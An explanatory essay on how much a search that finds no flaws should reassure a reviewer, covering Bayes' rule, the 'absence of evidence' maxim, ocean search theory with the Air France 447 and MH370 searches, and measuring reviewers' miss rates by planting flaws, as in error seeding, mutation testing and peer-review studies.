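# What an unsuccessful search for flaws entitles a reviewer to believe

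## What it means to search and find nothing

Reviewers, auditors and testers look for flaws in things that other people depend on, such as computer code, company accounts, medicines and AI models. A flaw here is any defect the review ought to find, whether accidental or deliberate. Many searches find none. Such an outcome, called a clean result, is evidence that the item has no flaw, but the strength of that evidence ranges from almost conclusive to almost worthless. It depends mainly on how likely the reviewer was to find a flaw if there was one, and on how common flaws are in similar items. Several fields have studied this question, including the theory of search for lost objects, medical statistics, software reliability and, more recently, the testing of AI models.

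On New Year's Eve 2011, a new feature went into OpenSSL, a free encryption library that many websites used to secure their connections. The feature's author, Robin Seggelmann, had forgotten to check the size of an incoming message, which let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from a vulnerable machine's memory. Another developer, Stephen Henson, reviewed the feature before adding it to the library but did not notice the missing check, according to Seggelmann's statement in The Register's *OpenSSL Heartbleed* (2014). The flaw, which became known as Heartbleed, stayed in the code for more than two years.

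Suppose a company in 2012 was deciding whether to use this version of OpenSSL, and knew only that a competent developer had read the new code and raised no objection. How much should that have reassured the company? The review could have been good evidence even though it missed the flaw, because a reviewer who catches 95 flaws in every 100 still misses five, and one of those may be a disaster. Heartbleed proves that Henson's chance of missing a flaw was above zero, but gives little idea of its size. To work out how much the review should have reassured it, the company needed some numbers and a rule for combining them.

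### Bayes' rule and the clean result

The base rate is the share of comparable items that have a flaw. If 30 of every 100 similar pieces of code have one, 30% is a reasonable probability that the next piece does, before anyone reviews it. The search power is the probability that a search finds a flaw if one is there. The miss rate is one minus the search power, so a search with a power of 80% has a miss rate of 20%. The false-alarm rate is the probability that a reviewer reports a flaw in an item that has none.

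Bayes' rule is the theorem for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a flaw are the probability that there is one divided by the probability that there is none, so a probability of 30% corresponds to odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Write F for "there is a flaw", C for "the review came back clean", and a vertical bar for "given". The definition of conditional probability then yields two equations:

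P(F | C) = P(C | F) × P(F) / P(C)

P(no F | C) = P(C | no F) × P(no F) / P(C)

Dividing one by the other removes P(C) and leaves:

odds after the clean result = odds before × P(C | F) / P(C | no F)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. If there is a flaw, the review comes back clean only when the reviewer misses it, which has a probability of one minus the search power. If there is no flaw, the review comes back clean unless the reviewer raises a false alarm. So:

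likelihood ratio of a clean result = (1 − search power) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

In many reviews, someone checks each reported flaw and throws out the spurious ones. The false-alarm rate is then close to zero, so the likelihood ratio for finding nothing is roughly the miss rate.

Suppose a reviewer with a search power of 80% checks 1,000 pieces of code, has no false alarms, and the base rate of flaws is 30%. The reviewer catches 240 of the 300 flawed pieces and passes the other 60, along with all 700 sound pieces. Of the 760 pieces that pass, 60 are flawed, so a clean result lowers the probability of a flaw from 30% to about 8%. This revised probability is called the posterior. If the reviewer's power were only 20%, 240 of the 940 pieces that pass would be flawed, and the posterior would be about 26%, even though the reviewer would report a clean result in the same words.

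The base rate matters just as much. The table gives the probability of a flaw after a clean result, assuming no false alarms:

| Base rate | Power 20% | Power 50% | Power 80% | Power 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.0% | 2.6% | 1.0% | 0.05% |
| 30% | 26% | 18% | 7.9% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 76% | 67% | 44% | 3.8% |

If four in five items have a flaw, and a reviewer who catches 80% of flaws finds none in an item, the probability that it has one is still 44%. If only one item in twenty has a flaw, the probability is 5% before anyone reviews it. An unreviewed item from a good source can therefore be much less likely to have a flaw than a reviewed one from a bad source.

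False alarms that nobody checks weaken a clean result, though usually not by much. If the reviewer with 80% power also wrongly flags 10% of sound code, only 630 sound pieces pass, and the posterior probability of a flaw rises from 7.9% to 8.7%. False alarms weaken the result much more as their rate approaches the search power. If a reviewer flags 80% of flawed items and 80% of sound ones, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a clean result doesn't change the probability of a flaw.

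People who hear of a clean result often don't know the search power behind it. For years, Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, paying old investors with new investors' money, while the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examined his business. The SEC had received detailed complaints that warranted a thorough investigation, but its three examinations and two investigations did not uncover the scheme, according to its inspector general's report, SEC OIG's *Review of the Commission's Process for Selecting Investment Advisers and Investment Companies* (2009). The inspector general also found that hesitant investors took comfort from this record and that Madoff himself brought it up to win them over, in a passage quoted in Rational Walk's *SEC Madoff Failures*. The investors' reasoning had the right form, but they wrongly assumed a high search power. The investigators had failed to pursue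 the most obvious leads, according to the summary of the inspector general's findings in the Washington Examiner's *Watchdog*.

### Is absence of evidence evidence of absence?

In the arithmetic above, even the weak reviewer's clean result lowered the probability of a flaw. This contradicts a literal reading of the popular maxim that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence.

Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, traces the maxim to a geological argument in the 1890s over stray boulders in England. One writer doubted that a glacier had carried them, since he could see no moraine (the ridge of debris that a glacier leaves at its front), and proposed that Danish pirates had brought them as anchors. In 1895 the geologist Thomas Sheppard replied that the lack of a moraine would not prove there had been no ice sheet, and credited the maxim to his colleague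 Dugald Bell. Two years later Bell argued that the sea had never covered a certain stretch of land, because it would have left traces in innumerable places and hardly anyone had found any. His two positions are consistent if searchers could easily miss a moraine but would be likely to find the traces of a sea.

There is a short proof that the maxim is false as it stands, which Eliezer Yudkowsky gives in an essay on the website Read the Sequences. Before a review, the probability of a flaw must equal the average of the probabilities one would hold after each possible outcome, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

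P(F) = P(finding) × P(F | finding) + P(clean) × P(F | clean)

The probability of a flaw before the search is the weighted average of its probabilities after a finding and after a clean result. So if a finding would raise the probability, a clean result must lower it. For the stronger reviewer above, the average is 24% × 100% + 76% × 7.9%, and for the weaker one it is 6% × 100% + 94% × 25.5%, both of which come to 30%. Someone who would take a reported flaw seriously but claims that a clean result makes no difference is inconsistent.

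The reply is that the difference can be as small as you like. If there are no false alarms, a clean result lowers the probability of a flaw by

base rate × (1 − base rate) × power / (1 − base rate × power)

which shrinks to zero as the power does. At a base rate of 30%, a search with 80% power takes 22 percentage points off the probability and one with 20% power takes off 4.5. At 5% power the drop is about one point, and at 1% it is a fifth of a point. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science whose analysis Brewer summarises, accepts that the maxim is false and thinks it survives because ignoring a difference that small seems harmless.

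The medical statisticians Altman and Bland (1995) had a more practical reason for repeating the maxim. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, they complained that doctors read "no significant difference" between two treatments as "no difference". Their main example is a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins, octreotide and sclerotherapy. The researchers reportedly calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. With so few, the trial had a 5% chance of a statistically significant result if the difference they cared about was real. By the usual convention, it also had a 5% chance if the treatments were identical. The likelihood ratio of a non-significant result was therefore 0.95/0.95, or 1, so the result on its own was no evidence about whether that difference existed. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the treatments were equally effective,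 although their 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of differences compatible with the data, extended to 20 percentage points.

That trial was extreme, but low power was normal. Altman and Bland cite a survey of 71 "negative" trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, of which only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between treatments. They also note that only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack had found a significant effect, but the pooled data showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Counting the other 19 trials as evidence against the drugs was a mistake, and it made doctors slow to appreciate the treatment. The habit persisted, and in *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, Altman and Bland (2004) discuss a trial whose authors had called removing the adenoids ineffective against ear infections,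 although their data were compatible with an 18% absolute reduction in risk.

Researchers can also get a clean result by searching weakly. In *Replication of null results*, Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2023) examined a project that had repeated 15 cancer-biology experiments originally reported as showing no effect. The project counted a replication as a success if neither study was significant, and 11 of the 15 passed. But a researcher can nearly always pass such a test by running a tiny study. Pawel and colleagues instead asked whether both studies in a pair had ruled out an effect larger than 0.74 standard deviations, a generous margin, and only four of the 15 pairs had. Software reviewers face the same temptation, since they are less likely to find flaws if they open fewer files.

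Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, sets out the conditions under which a failed search counts as evidence. The searcher must not already be certain of the answer, the sign must be more likely to turn up if the thing exists than if it does not, and the searcher must take account of everything else he or she knows. Stephens imagines looking for bear tracks in the snow around a cabin. Finding none is evidence that no bear has visited, unless a friend staying there likes to cover up bear tracks, in which case the snow looks the same either way. The absence of tracks is not evidence either if nobody went out to look, because the chance of seeing tracks is then about zero whether a bear came or not. In the terms used here, a search that never took place has a power of zero and a likelihood ratio of 1. The phrase "no known flaws" can describe a program that nobody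 has ever read as well as one that experts studied for a month.

Stephens concedes that his argument gives the direction of the change in belief but not its size. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, finds some truth in the maxim here. His example is an expedition that digs for the fossil of a species that may or may not have existed. If the diggers find the fossil, everyone agrees that the species existed. If they don't, the conclusion depends on the miss rate, which depends in turn on how the animal lived, how often its remains fossilized and whether the expedition dug in the right place. Scientists will agree that the failed dig is evidence against the species' existence, but because they will disagree about all of these factors, they won't be able to say whether the species probably never existed or whether nobody has looked hard enough. Strevens proposes that the maxim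 really means that a failed search is not *objective* evidence of absence, though he admits that this may go a little too far.

His objection applies to reviews, too. Suppose two people agree on a 30% base rate of flaws, but one thinks the reviewer would catch a flaw 80% of the time and the other thinks 20%. After the same clean result, the first will put the chance of a flaw at 8% and the second at 26%. The problem is less serious for reviews than for fossils, because an organisation can measure its reviewers' miss rate, for instance by planting known flaws for them to find.

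Brewer defends failed searches on other grounds. Geologists who ask when the Earth's plates began to move have little hope of finding rocks from the earliest periods, so the absence of those rocks should hardly count as evidence. Brewer argues that they should treat it as evidence anyway, because doing so pushes them to investigate why the rocks are missing. This seems a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't change the probability, which anyone deciding whether to rely on the thing under review needs to know.

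### Three claims that a clean result might support

People who cite a clean result may mean that the item has no flaw of the kind the reviewer searched for, that it has no flaw of any kind, or that it fails less often than a stated rate. These claims need different evidence, and much of the trouble with clean results comes from treating evidence for one claim as evidence for another.

The claim about the kind of flaw searched for is the easiest to support. Brown and Key (2019), in *You look but do not find*, describe a person who thinks the missing keys may be on the bookshelf, sees only books there and concludes that the keys are somewhere else. The search has nearly 100% power to detect keys on the bookshelf and none to detect keys in a coat pocket. Strevens allows an exception for cases like this, in which the searcher has covered the whole space. Software testers can sometimes do this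 exactly, for example by trying every input to a function that accepts only 256. Disputes arise over whether a search covered everything. Brown and Key hold that fish do not feel pain, because nobody has found in fish the brain circuitry that pain requires. Their critics accept that the search found nothing, but answer that some unidentified region of the fish brain might serve the same function.

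A search can find no flaws of one kind where there are many of another. SEC OIG's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009) found no evidence that any improper connection to Madoff had influenced the SEC staff who examined him, but it found incompetence throughout.

A clean search supports the claim that an item has no flaws only if the search was likely to find every kind of flaw the item might have. Suppose that 20% of programs have a flaw of type A, another 10% have a flaw of type B, and no program has both. A tool catches 95% of type A flaws and none of type B. Out of 100 programs, it passes 81: one with a type A flaw, ten with a type B flaw and 70 sound ones. After a clean result, the probability of a type A flaw is only about 1%, but the probability of some flaw is still nearly 14%, almost all of it from type B. The probability of type B has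 risen from 10% to 12%, because the tool has removed most of the programs that had type A instead. (If the two types occurred independently, it would stay at 10%.) Something like this happened with Heartbleed. Wheeler, in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*, notes that many widely used tools and techniques for finding such defects missed it, so a clean report from them could have been accurate about many other errors while giving very little evidence about this one.

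A reviewer who claims that failures are rarer than some bound accepts that a flaw may exist, and is making a claim only about how often it causes failures. Pawel and colleagues treat null results the same way. Since no experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero, they ask whether the data rule out an effect larger than a chosen margin. They warn that researchers should choose the margin before seeing the data, because anyone who chooses it afterwards can pick one that gives the result they want. Similarly, a software tester can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate from a long run of tests without a failure.

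A bound of this sort holds only for conditions like those of the test. OpenSSL's missing length check made no difference when a message stated its length correctly, as ordinary users' messages did. A tester who sampled millions of such messages would have seen no failures and could have correctly put a very low bound on the failure rate in normal use. That bound would have offered no protection against an attacker, who could cause the failure every time by sending a message that misstated its length.

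## Updating beliefs after a fruitless search for a lost object

Most calculations so far gave each search a single power, as if the reviewer had examined every part of the item equally well. Real reviewers read some files closely, skim others and never open the rest, so a clean result should lower suspicion of some parts much more than others. The standard method for tracking these differences comes from searches at sea. During the Second World War, a US Navy research group sought more efficient ways to detect enemy submarines. Bernard Koopman, a mathematician in the group, set out a theory of search in 1946, and planners have since used it to look for sunken ships, missing sailors and crashed aircraft.

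### Cells, probabilities and miss rates

The searchers divide the area into cells and give each cell a probability that the object is there. For each cell they also estimate the chance that their search would find the object if it were there. When a search fails, they multiply each cell's probability by the miss rate of the search in that cell. The products no longer add up to 100%, so they divide each one by the total:

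new probability of a cell = old probability × miss rate in that cell / total of these products over all cells

A cell that nobody searched has a miss rate of 1. The formula is Bayes' rule again, applied to many possibilities at once.

A reviewer can use the same formula after adding a cell for "no flaw". Suppose a program has at most one serious flaw. The reviewer thinks there is a 40% chance that it is in the login code, 20% that it is in the payment code and 10% that it is in the reporting code, which leaves 30% for no flaw. The reviewer searches the login code with a power of 75% and finds nothing.

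| Possibility | Before | Miss rate | Product | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in login code | 40% | 0.25 | 10% | 14% |
| Flaw in payment code | 20% | 1 | 20% | 29% |
| Flaw in reporting code | 10% | 1 | 10% | 14% |
| No flaw | 30% | 1 | 30% | 43% |
| Total | 100% | | 70% | 100% |

The reviewer is now more confident that the program has no flaw, but also more suspicious of the payment code, which nobody has looked at. The search made the login code a much less likely place for the flaw, which made the other possibilities more likely, all in the same proportion. The odds of a flaw in the payment code against no flaw are therefore still two to three, as they were before the search.

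The chance of some flaw has fallen only from 70% to 57%. The search had a power of 75% in the login code, but if there was a flaw, the chance that it was there was only four in seven, so the power against the whole program was 43%. People who report a reviewer's power usually mean the power in the places the reviewer examined, which can be much higher than the power against the whole program.

The reviewer can also use the updated figures to decide where to look next. Another search with 75% power has a 21% chance of finding a flaw if it covers the payment code, but only an 11% chance if it covers the login code again. If the reviewer searches the payment code and finds nothing there either, the probability of no flaw rises to 55%, the probability of a flaw in the payment code drops to 9%, and the login and reporting code are at 18% each.

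### How much effort to spend in each place

Power usually grows with effort, and search theorists describe this growth with a detection function, which gives the chance of finding the object in a cell for each amount of effort spent there. The most common one, which goes back to Koopman's work, is exponential:

chance of detection = 1 − e^(−αy)

Here y is the effort spent in the cell and α is how effective each unit of effort is there. For a ship towing a sensor, αy is the area the sensor sweeps divided by the area of the cell. If the ship sweeps an area equal to the whole cell, the formula gives it only a 63% chance of finding the object, because its path overlaps itself in some places and leaves gaps in others. Sweeping twice that area gives 86%, and three times gives 95%. Returns diminish because each further sweep of that size has the same 63% chance of finding an object that the earlier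 ones missed.

Hong (2023), in *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan*, explains how to divide a fixed amount of effort among cells. Each cell has a rate of return, the extra chance of success from a little more effort there, which for the exponential function is the cell's starting probability × α × e^(−αy). The searcher begins with the cell that has the highest return, stays there until its return drops to that of the next-best cell, then works on both so that their returns fall together, and so on until the effort runs out. The starting probability times e^(−αy) is also the cell's probability after a failed search, before rescaling, so the rule amounts to searching wherever the current probability times α is highest. A place with a 20% chance of holding the object therefore comes before one with 40% if searching it is three times as productive.

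Hong's example, from a 1975 textbook by the search theorist Lawrence Stone, has two cells. Suppose one has an 80% chance of containing the object and the other 20%, and the searcher has three units of effort, each with a 63% chance of finding the object if used in the right cell. Under the rule, the searcher puts about 1.4 units into the likelier cell and then splits the rest evenly, for totals of 2.2 and 0.8. This gives an 82% chance of success, against 78% for an even split and 76% for putting all three units into the likelier cell.

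That 82% is only as reliable as the starting probabilities. If the object is really in the less likely cell, the same plan has a 55% chance of finding it, because only the effort spent in the right place counts. Hong (2026), in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, points out that the plan with the best actual chance of detection would put all the effort where the object is, which the searcher can't do without already knowing the location. Hong also proves that a searcher who follows the rule is almost certain to succeed eventually, provided that effort is unlimited, enough of it makes detection practically certain, and the starting probabilities don't exclude the object's real location. A cell that starts at zero stays at zero after any number of failed searches, since multiplying and rescaling can't change it.

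### Air France Flight 447

The US Navy used these methods in 1968 to look for the USS Scorpion, a nuclear submarine that failed to return to Norfolk, Virginia. Searchers found the wreck within 260 yards of the cell with the highest probability, according to *Bayesian Search for Missing Aircraft* (Keller, 2015), a talk by an analyst at Metron, an American consulting firm that plans such searches. Underwater sound recordings had also helped to narrow the search to a small area, so the success wasn't due to these methods alone. The search for an Air France airliner is more instructive because several searches failed before one succeeded, and the analysts published the power they assigned to each.

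Air France Flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The French accident investigators, the BEA, worked out from its last messages that it must have come down within 40 nautical miles (74 km) of its last reported position. They searched that circle of about 17,000 square kilometres in 2009 and 2010 without finding the wreck, and in July 2010 they asked Metron for a map of where it was likely to be. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, describe how they drew it.

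The analysts had contradictory information, so they organised it into three scenarios and gave each a weight. They put 35% on the assumption that the wreck was equally likely to be anywhere in the circle. Another 35% went to a pattern based on nine earlier crashes in which pilots had lost control at cruising height, all of which had ended within 20 nautical miles of where the emergency began. The remaining 30% went to a calculation that traced the drift of bodies recovered from the sea backwards through the estimated winds and currents. The analysts gave this scenario less weight because they had little confidence in the estimates of the currents. They drew 75,000 possible positions from the mixture, then reduced the weight of each position according to how likely each failed search was to have found a wreck there.

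Aircraft and ships searched for floating debris for almost six days before they found any. For each possible crash site, the analysts simulated where debris would have drifted and estimated the chance that searchers would have seen it, using US Coast Guard tables on spotting a four-man raft. These estimates made such a long failure improbable, so the analysts assumed a 70% chance that the search had been ineffective for reasons unknown to them. As a result, even a site whose debris the searchers could hardly have missed kept at least 70% of its weight.

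From 10 June to 10 July 2009, two ships listened for the acoustic beacons attached to the two flight recorders of Air France Flight 447. *Search Analysis for the Underwater Wreckage of Air France Flight 447*, by Stone, Keller and colleagues, calculates that the sensors would detect a working beacon within 1,730 metres at least 90% of the time. The analysts capped the figure at 90% because they had found that estimates from manufacturers and operators tend to be optimistic. They gave each beacon an 80% chance of surviving the crash. If the two survived or failed independently, the chance of hearing at least one was 92%, and if they always shared the same fate, it was 72%. The analysts gave independence a weight of a quarter and a shared fate a weight of three quarters, which came to 77%. They halved this to 38.5% for the last ten days, when the batteries were past their rated life.

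The BEA then turned to sonar, which can detect wreckage on the seabed that emits no signal. In August 2009 a ship scanned an area south of the last known position, which the BEA chose partly because nobody had searched it. In April and May 2010, two teams scanned a rectangle to the north and west, and then further areas to the south and west. Oceanographers had recommended the rectangle based on their study of the drift, and described it as a 95% confidence zone. The analysts gave both sonar searches a detection probability of 90%, except in some difficult terrain in 2010, where they used 50% or 10%. They had some evidence that the equipment worked, because the crews had picked up objects as small as oil drums.

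On these figures, the underwater searches had a combined 58% chance of finding the wreck by May 2010. If both beacons had been dead, the listening ships could not have found anything, and the chance would have been only 29%. The analysts were unsure whether the beacons had worked, so they drew an alternative map that left out the listening search. This raised the probability that the wreck lay near the last known position, an area the listening ships had covered thoroughly.

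The next search started near the centre of the circle, and on 3 April 2011, after a week, it found the wreck about 14,000 feet down. The site was within the area the ships had covered in 2009. The BEA later recovered one of the beacons and connected it to a fully charged battery, but it produced no signal. Accounts differ on which map guided the search. Stone and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the BEA had used the map that included the listening search, while Keller, one of the four analysts, said in her 2015 talk that it had chosen the map that assumed dead beacons. The wreck was in a high-probability area of the map that assumed dead beacons.

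The 77% figure already allowed for dead beacons, but the way the analysts applied it could understate the chance of missing the wreck. They estimated a 16% chance that neither beacon had survived. They multiplied the weight of a possible site by 0.23 for each ship's path that came within range, so two passes would leave 5% of it. But if the beacons were silent, a second pass would fail for the same reason as the first, so the miss rate could not fall below 16% however many passes the ships made. Stone and colleagues acknowledge that they should have calculated the probabilities of beacon failure and of the wreck's location jointly. Such a calculation also shows that the failed searches should have raised the probability that both beacons were dead, from 16% to roughly 27% on the analysts' figures. That probability was about 70% if the wreck was somewhere the ships had passed once.

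The statistician Alan Welsh draws a similar lesson in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014). He observes that the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had assumed that it couldn't be in an area they had already covered. He is more cautious about how much credit the method deserves. Stone and colleagues claim that failing to use a Bayesian approach in 2010 delayed the discovery by up to a year. Welsh replies that the earlier searchers may have gone wrong because of their information and beliefs rather than their technique, and he credits the skill of the people who used the method. The case supports both views. The oceanographers' 95% rectangle did not contain the wreck, and the analysts avoided that mistake by giving the drift evidence a weight of only 30% and spreading another 35% evenly over the circle. But they relied on judgement to choose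 those weights and to set aside the listening search.

### Malaysia Airlines Flight 370

Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 vanished on 8 March 2014 on its way from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing with 239 people on board. The last radar contact came about six hours before the crash, and for the time after that, investigators had only a few automatic exchanges between the aircraft and a satellite. According to Keller, the BEA started the Air France search with a circle of 17,240 square kilometres, while the Australian investigators started with a priority area of 60,000 square kilometres and a wide area of 1,120,000.

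Nobody doubts that flight MH370 crashed. AGI's *Volo MH370, riprendono le ricerche dell'aereo scomparso nel 2014* (2026) reports that investigators have identified with certainty three of its wing parts, which washed up in Réunion, Tanzania and Mauritius. An international search covered about 120,000 square kilometres of the southern Indian Ocean and ended in January 2017 without finding the main wreckage. Ocean Infinity, a marine robotics company, searched more than 112,000 square kilometres in 2018 and also found nothing. KIOS's *12 years on, renewed hunt for missing Malaysia Airlines flight* (2026) reports that the company searched another 7,571 square kilometres over 28 days between March 2025 and January 2026, with no confirmed finding. Malaysia pays the company 70 million dollars if it finds the wreck and nothing otherwise.

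In June 2026 the Malaysian government extended Ocean Infinity's contract by a year so that the company could search the remaining 7,429 square kilometres, according to *Ocean Infinity's search for MH370 due to resume on December 6* (Gartland, 2026). The victims' families said the search was resuming on 6 December 2026, according to a Reuters story that Arab News published that day, *Search for missing MH370 plane resumes, families say* (2026). The main wreckage was still missing.

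Suppose the planners had put an 80% chance on the wreck being in a zone, and a search of the whole zone had a 90% chance of finding it if it was there. If they found nothing, the chance that the wreck was outside the zone would rise from 20% to 71% (0.20 / (0.20 + 0.08)). It would then be more likely that the planners had drawn the zone wrongly than that the searchers had missed the wreck. Gartland describes some investigators who doubt the satellite data and others who accept the data but dispute what the planners inferred from it. Among the latter, the oceanographer Charitha Pattiaratchi and the amateur investigator Blaine Gibson argue for searching further north and less narrowly along the line that planners derived from the last satellite exchange. The searchers have covered less than a quarter of the wide area in Keller's comparison, even if none of their searches overlapped.

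### From the seabed to code, proofs and plans

For a reviewer, the cells can be the components of a program, the steps of a proof or the assumptions behind a plan. They can also be kinds of flaw, such as errors in handling memory or in checking passwords. A reviewer who records how much effort went into each cell can report which parts are still suspect, which is more useful than a single verdict on the whole. The allocation rule also carries over, and a "no flaw" cell doesn't change it, because searching that cell can't find anything.

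The dead beacons have an equivalent in software. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an automated scanner is misconfigured and silently skips the files it should examine. Running it ten times with the same settings still leaves a miss rate of at least 10%. Marking a component as "reviewed" and never returning to it is the mistake Welsh describes, because it assumes a miss rate of zero.

The biggest difference from most reviews is that a lost aircraft certainly exists. Hong starts from an area that the searcher is certain contains the object, so a failed search can only move probability from one place to another. Some reviews also start with an error that must exist, as when a program has crashed or a company's accounts don't balance, and a reviewer who fails to find it in one place should look harder elsewhere. In most reviews there may be no flaw, so each failed search shifts some probability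 to that possibility.

Reviewers also rarely have anything like the 40-mile circle, which followed from how far an aircraft could have flown in the time available. No such calculation gives a complete list of the ways a program can fail. Suppose the reviewer in the earlier example sets aside 5% for a kind of flaw that isn't on the list and leaves 25% for no flaw. If searches of the login, payment and reporting code all had nearly perfect power and found nothing, only the 5% and 25% would remain, so the probability of no flaw would be 25/30, or 83%. More work on the listed places could not raise it above 83%.

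Unlike a search for one lost aircraft, a review of a program may have many flaws to find. The probability of a flaw in the payment code rose in the table because the example allowed at most one flaw. If flaws in different components occurred independently, it would have stayed at 20%, as with the type A and type B flaws earlier. It could also fall. Suppose that half of all programmers are careful and leave a flaw in 5% of their components, while the other half are careless and leave one in 35%. If one programmer wrote the whole program, a clean search of the login code with 75% power would suggest that the programmer is careful, and the probability of a flaw in the payment code would drop from 20% to 18%. A reviewer therefore has to decide how flaws in different places are related before drawing any conclusion about the places that nobody searched.

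Detection functions are also harder to obtain for review than for sonar search. Hong assumes that searchers have derived theirs from physical laws or estimated them reliably through repeated tests, and sonar crews can do both. Few organisations know how a reviewer's chance of finding a flaw grows with hours of reading. The exponential function assumes that the rate of success per hour never drops, which is wrong if the flaws that survive a long search are the hard ones. Unlike a wreck, a flaw can also be hidden deliberately in the cell that reviewers are least likely to search.

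## Planting flaws to measure how many a reviewer finds

A sonar crew can measure its miss rate by towing the equipment past an object whose position it knows. A reviewer can't do this in ordinary work, because after a clean result nobody knows whether there was a flaw to find. A long record of reviews doesn't reveal the miss rate either. If there are no false alarms, the share of items in which a reviewer reports a flaw is the base rate times the search power. A reviewer who reports flaws in 6% of items may have a power of 20% where 30% of items have flaws, or 75% where 8% do.

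An organisation can tell these two situations apart by planting flaws and counting how many the reviewer finds. Because the planted flaws are known to exist, the share that the reviewer finds is a direct estimate of the power. Security agencies do this when they send undercover testers through checkpoints, and AI researchers do it when they train hidden objectives into a model for auditors to uncover.

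### What a clean result suggests about the reviewer

Suppose there is an even chance that an item has a flaw. The reviewer is equally likely to be strong, with 90% power, or weak, with 10%, and the review comes back clean. The calculation has the same form as the one for cells on the seabed, with four possibilities:

| Possibility | Before | Chance of a clean result | Product | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
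| Flaw, strong reviewer | 25% | 0.1 | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Flaw, weak reviewer | 25% | 0.9 | 22.5% | 30% |
| No flaw, strong reviewer | 25% | 1 | 25% | 33.3% |
| No flaw, weak reviewer | 25% | 1 | 25% | 33.3% |
| Total | 100% | | 75% | 100% |

The probability of a flaw falls from 50% to one third, just as it would if the reviewer were known to have a power of 50%, because only the average power matters for a single review. The probability that the reviewer is weak also rises, from 50% to about 63%, because weak reviewers return clean results more often than strong ones do.

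This second effect grows with each item the reviewer passes. Suppose the same reviewer checks ten separate items, each with an even chance of a flaw, and passes them all. A weak reviewer passes an item 95% of the time and a strong one 55% of the time, so ten passes in a row are about 236 times as likely from a weak reviewer. The reviewer is now almost certainly weak, and the chance of a flaw in each item is 47%, higher than after one pass. This conclusion assumes that the base rate is known. If it is uncertain, the ten passes also suggest that the items are better than expected.

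A single planted flaw would help a lot here. If the reviewer finds it, the probability that the reviewer is strong rises to 90%, and a clean result on another item then lowers the chance of a flaw in that item from 50% to 15%. If the reviewer misses it, a clean result lowers that chance only to 45%.

### From a count to a miss rate

In practice the power could be anything from zero to 100%, and an organisation needs more than one planted flaw to estimate it. Suppose a reviewer finds 17 of 20. The obvious estimate of the miss rate is 3/20, or 15%, but 20 flaws are a small sample. If every miss rate from zero to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand (a uniform prior), Bayes' rule gives:

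expected miss rate = (planted flaws missed + 1) / (planted flaws + 2) = 4/22, or about 18%

The uniform prior has the same effect as having already seen the reviewer find one flaw and miss another. There is a 95% chance that the true miss rate lies between about 5% and 36%. At a base rate of 30%, a clean result from this reviewer lowers the probability of a flaw to about 7%, or to 13% if the true miss rate is 36%.

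A reviewer who finds all 20 planted flaws still has an expected miss rate of 1/22, or 4.5%, and one who misses 14% of flaws will find all 20 about one time in twenty. Planting more flaws narrows the range of plausible miss rates. Finding 170 of 200 puts the miss rate between about 11% and 21%.

### Planting flaws in software

Harlan Mills, a mathematician at IBM, proposed in the early 1970s that programmers plant errors in a program to estimate how many real ones it contained. Software engineers call this error seeding. Mills assumed that testers find the same fraction of real flaws as of planted ones, which gives:

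total real flaws = real flaws found × planted flaws / planted flaws found

An exercise in Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* has testers find 73 of 100 planted flaws along with 219 real ones. The estimate is 219 × 100/73, or 300 real flaws, of which 81 are still in the program. (Two reviewers who work separately can make a similar estimate from the overlap between their findings, without planting anything.)

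The formula is no use when testers find no real flaws, because it then puts the total number of real flaws at zero, whether testers found 99 of the planted flaws or only one. A reviewer can still use the number of planted flaws found to estimate the miss rate, and combine that with the base rate as above.

Testers can also choose the miss rate in advance by deciding how many flaws to plant and working until they have found them all. If the program has one real flaw that is exactly as hard to find as the planted ones, it is equally likely to turn up at any point in the sequence, and the testers miss it only if it would have come last. With 19 planted flaws, the chance of that is one in 20, so the miss rate is 5%. Planting the flaws in a copy avoids the risk of leaving them in the program.

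Mutation testing automates the planting. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, and runs the same tests on every copy. If any test gives a different result on a changed copy, called a mutant, than on the original, the tests have caught that mutant. Simon Fraser University's example is a program that divides x by y by subtracting y repeatedly and counting the subtractions. One mutant starts the count at one instead of zero, another starts subtracting from y instead of x, and a third counts downwards. A test that divides 5 by 5 catches two of them. It misses the mutant that starts from y, because x and y are equal. With an added test that divides 6 by 2, the tests catch all three.

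This method of measuring the tests' power assumes that competent programmers write nearly correct programs, so that a single small change is a fair model of a real mistake. It also assumes that tests that catch simple mistakes will catch most complicated ones. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program on every input, so they have no flaw for a test to catch, and no procedure can identify all of them. Testers who count these mutants as misses will underestimate the tests' power.

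### Planting errors in scientific papers

In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), Godlee and colleagues inserted eight weaknesses into a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, then sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on two on average, a power of about 25% per weakness. A few reviewers noticed four or five, and many noticed none. Performance did not differ significantly when the authors' identities were hidden, when reviewers were asked to sign their reports, or when reviewers didn't know they were in a study.

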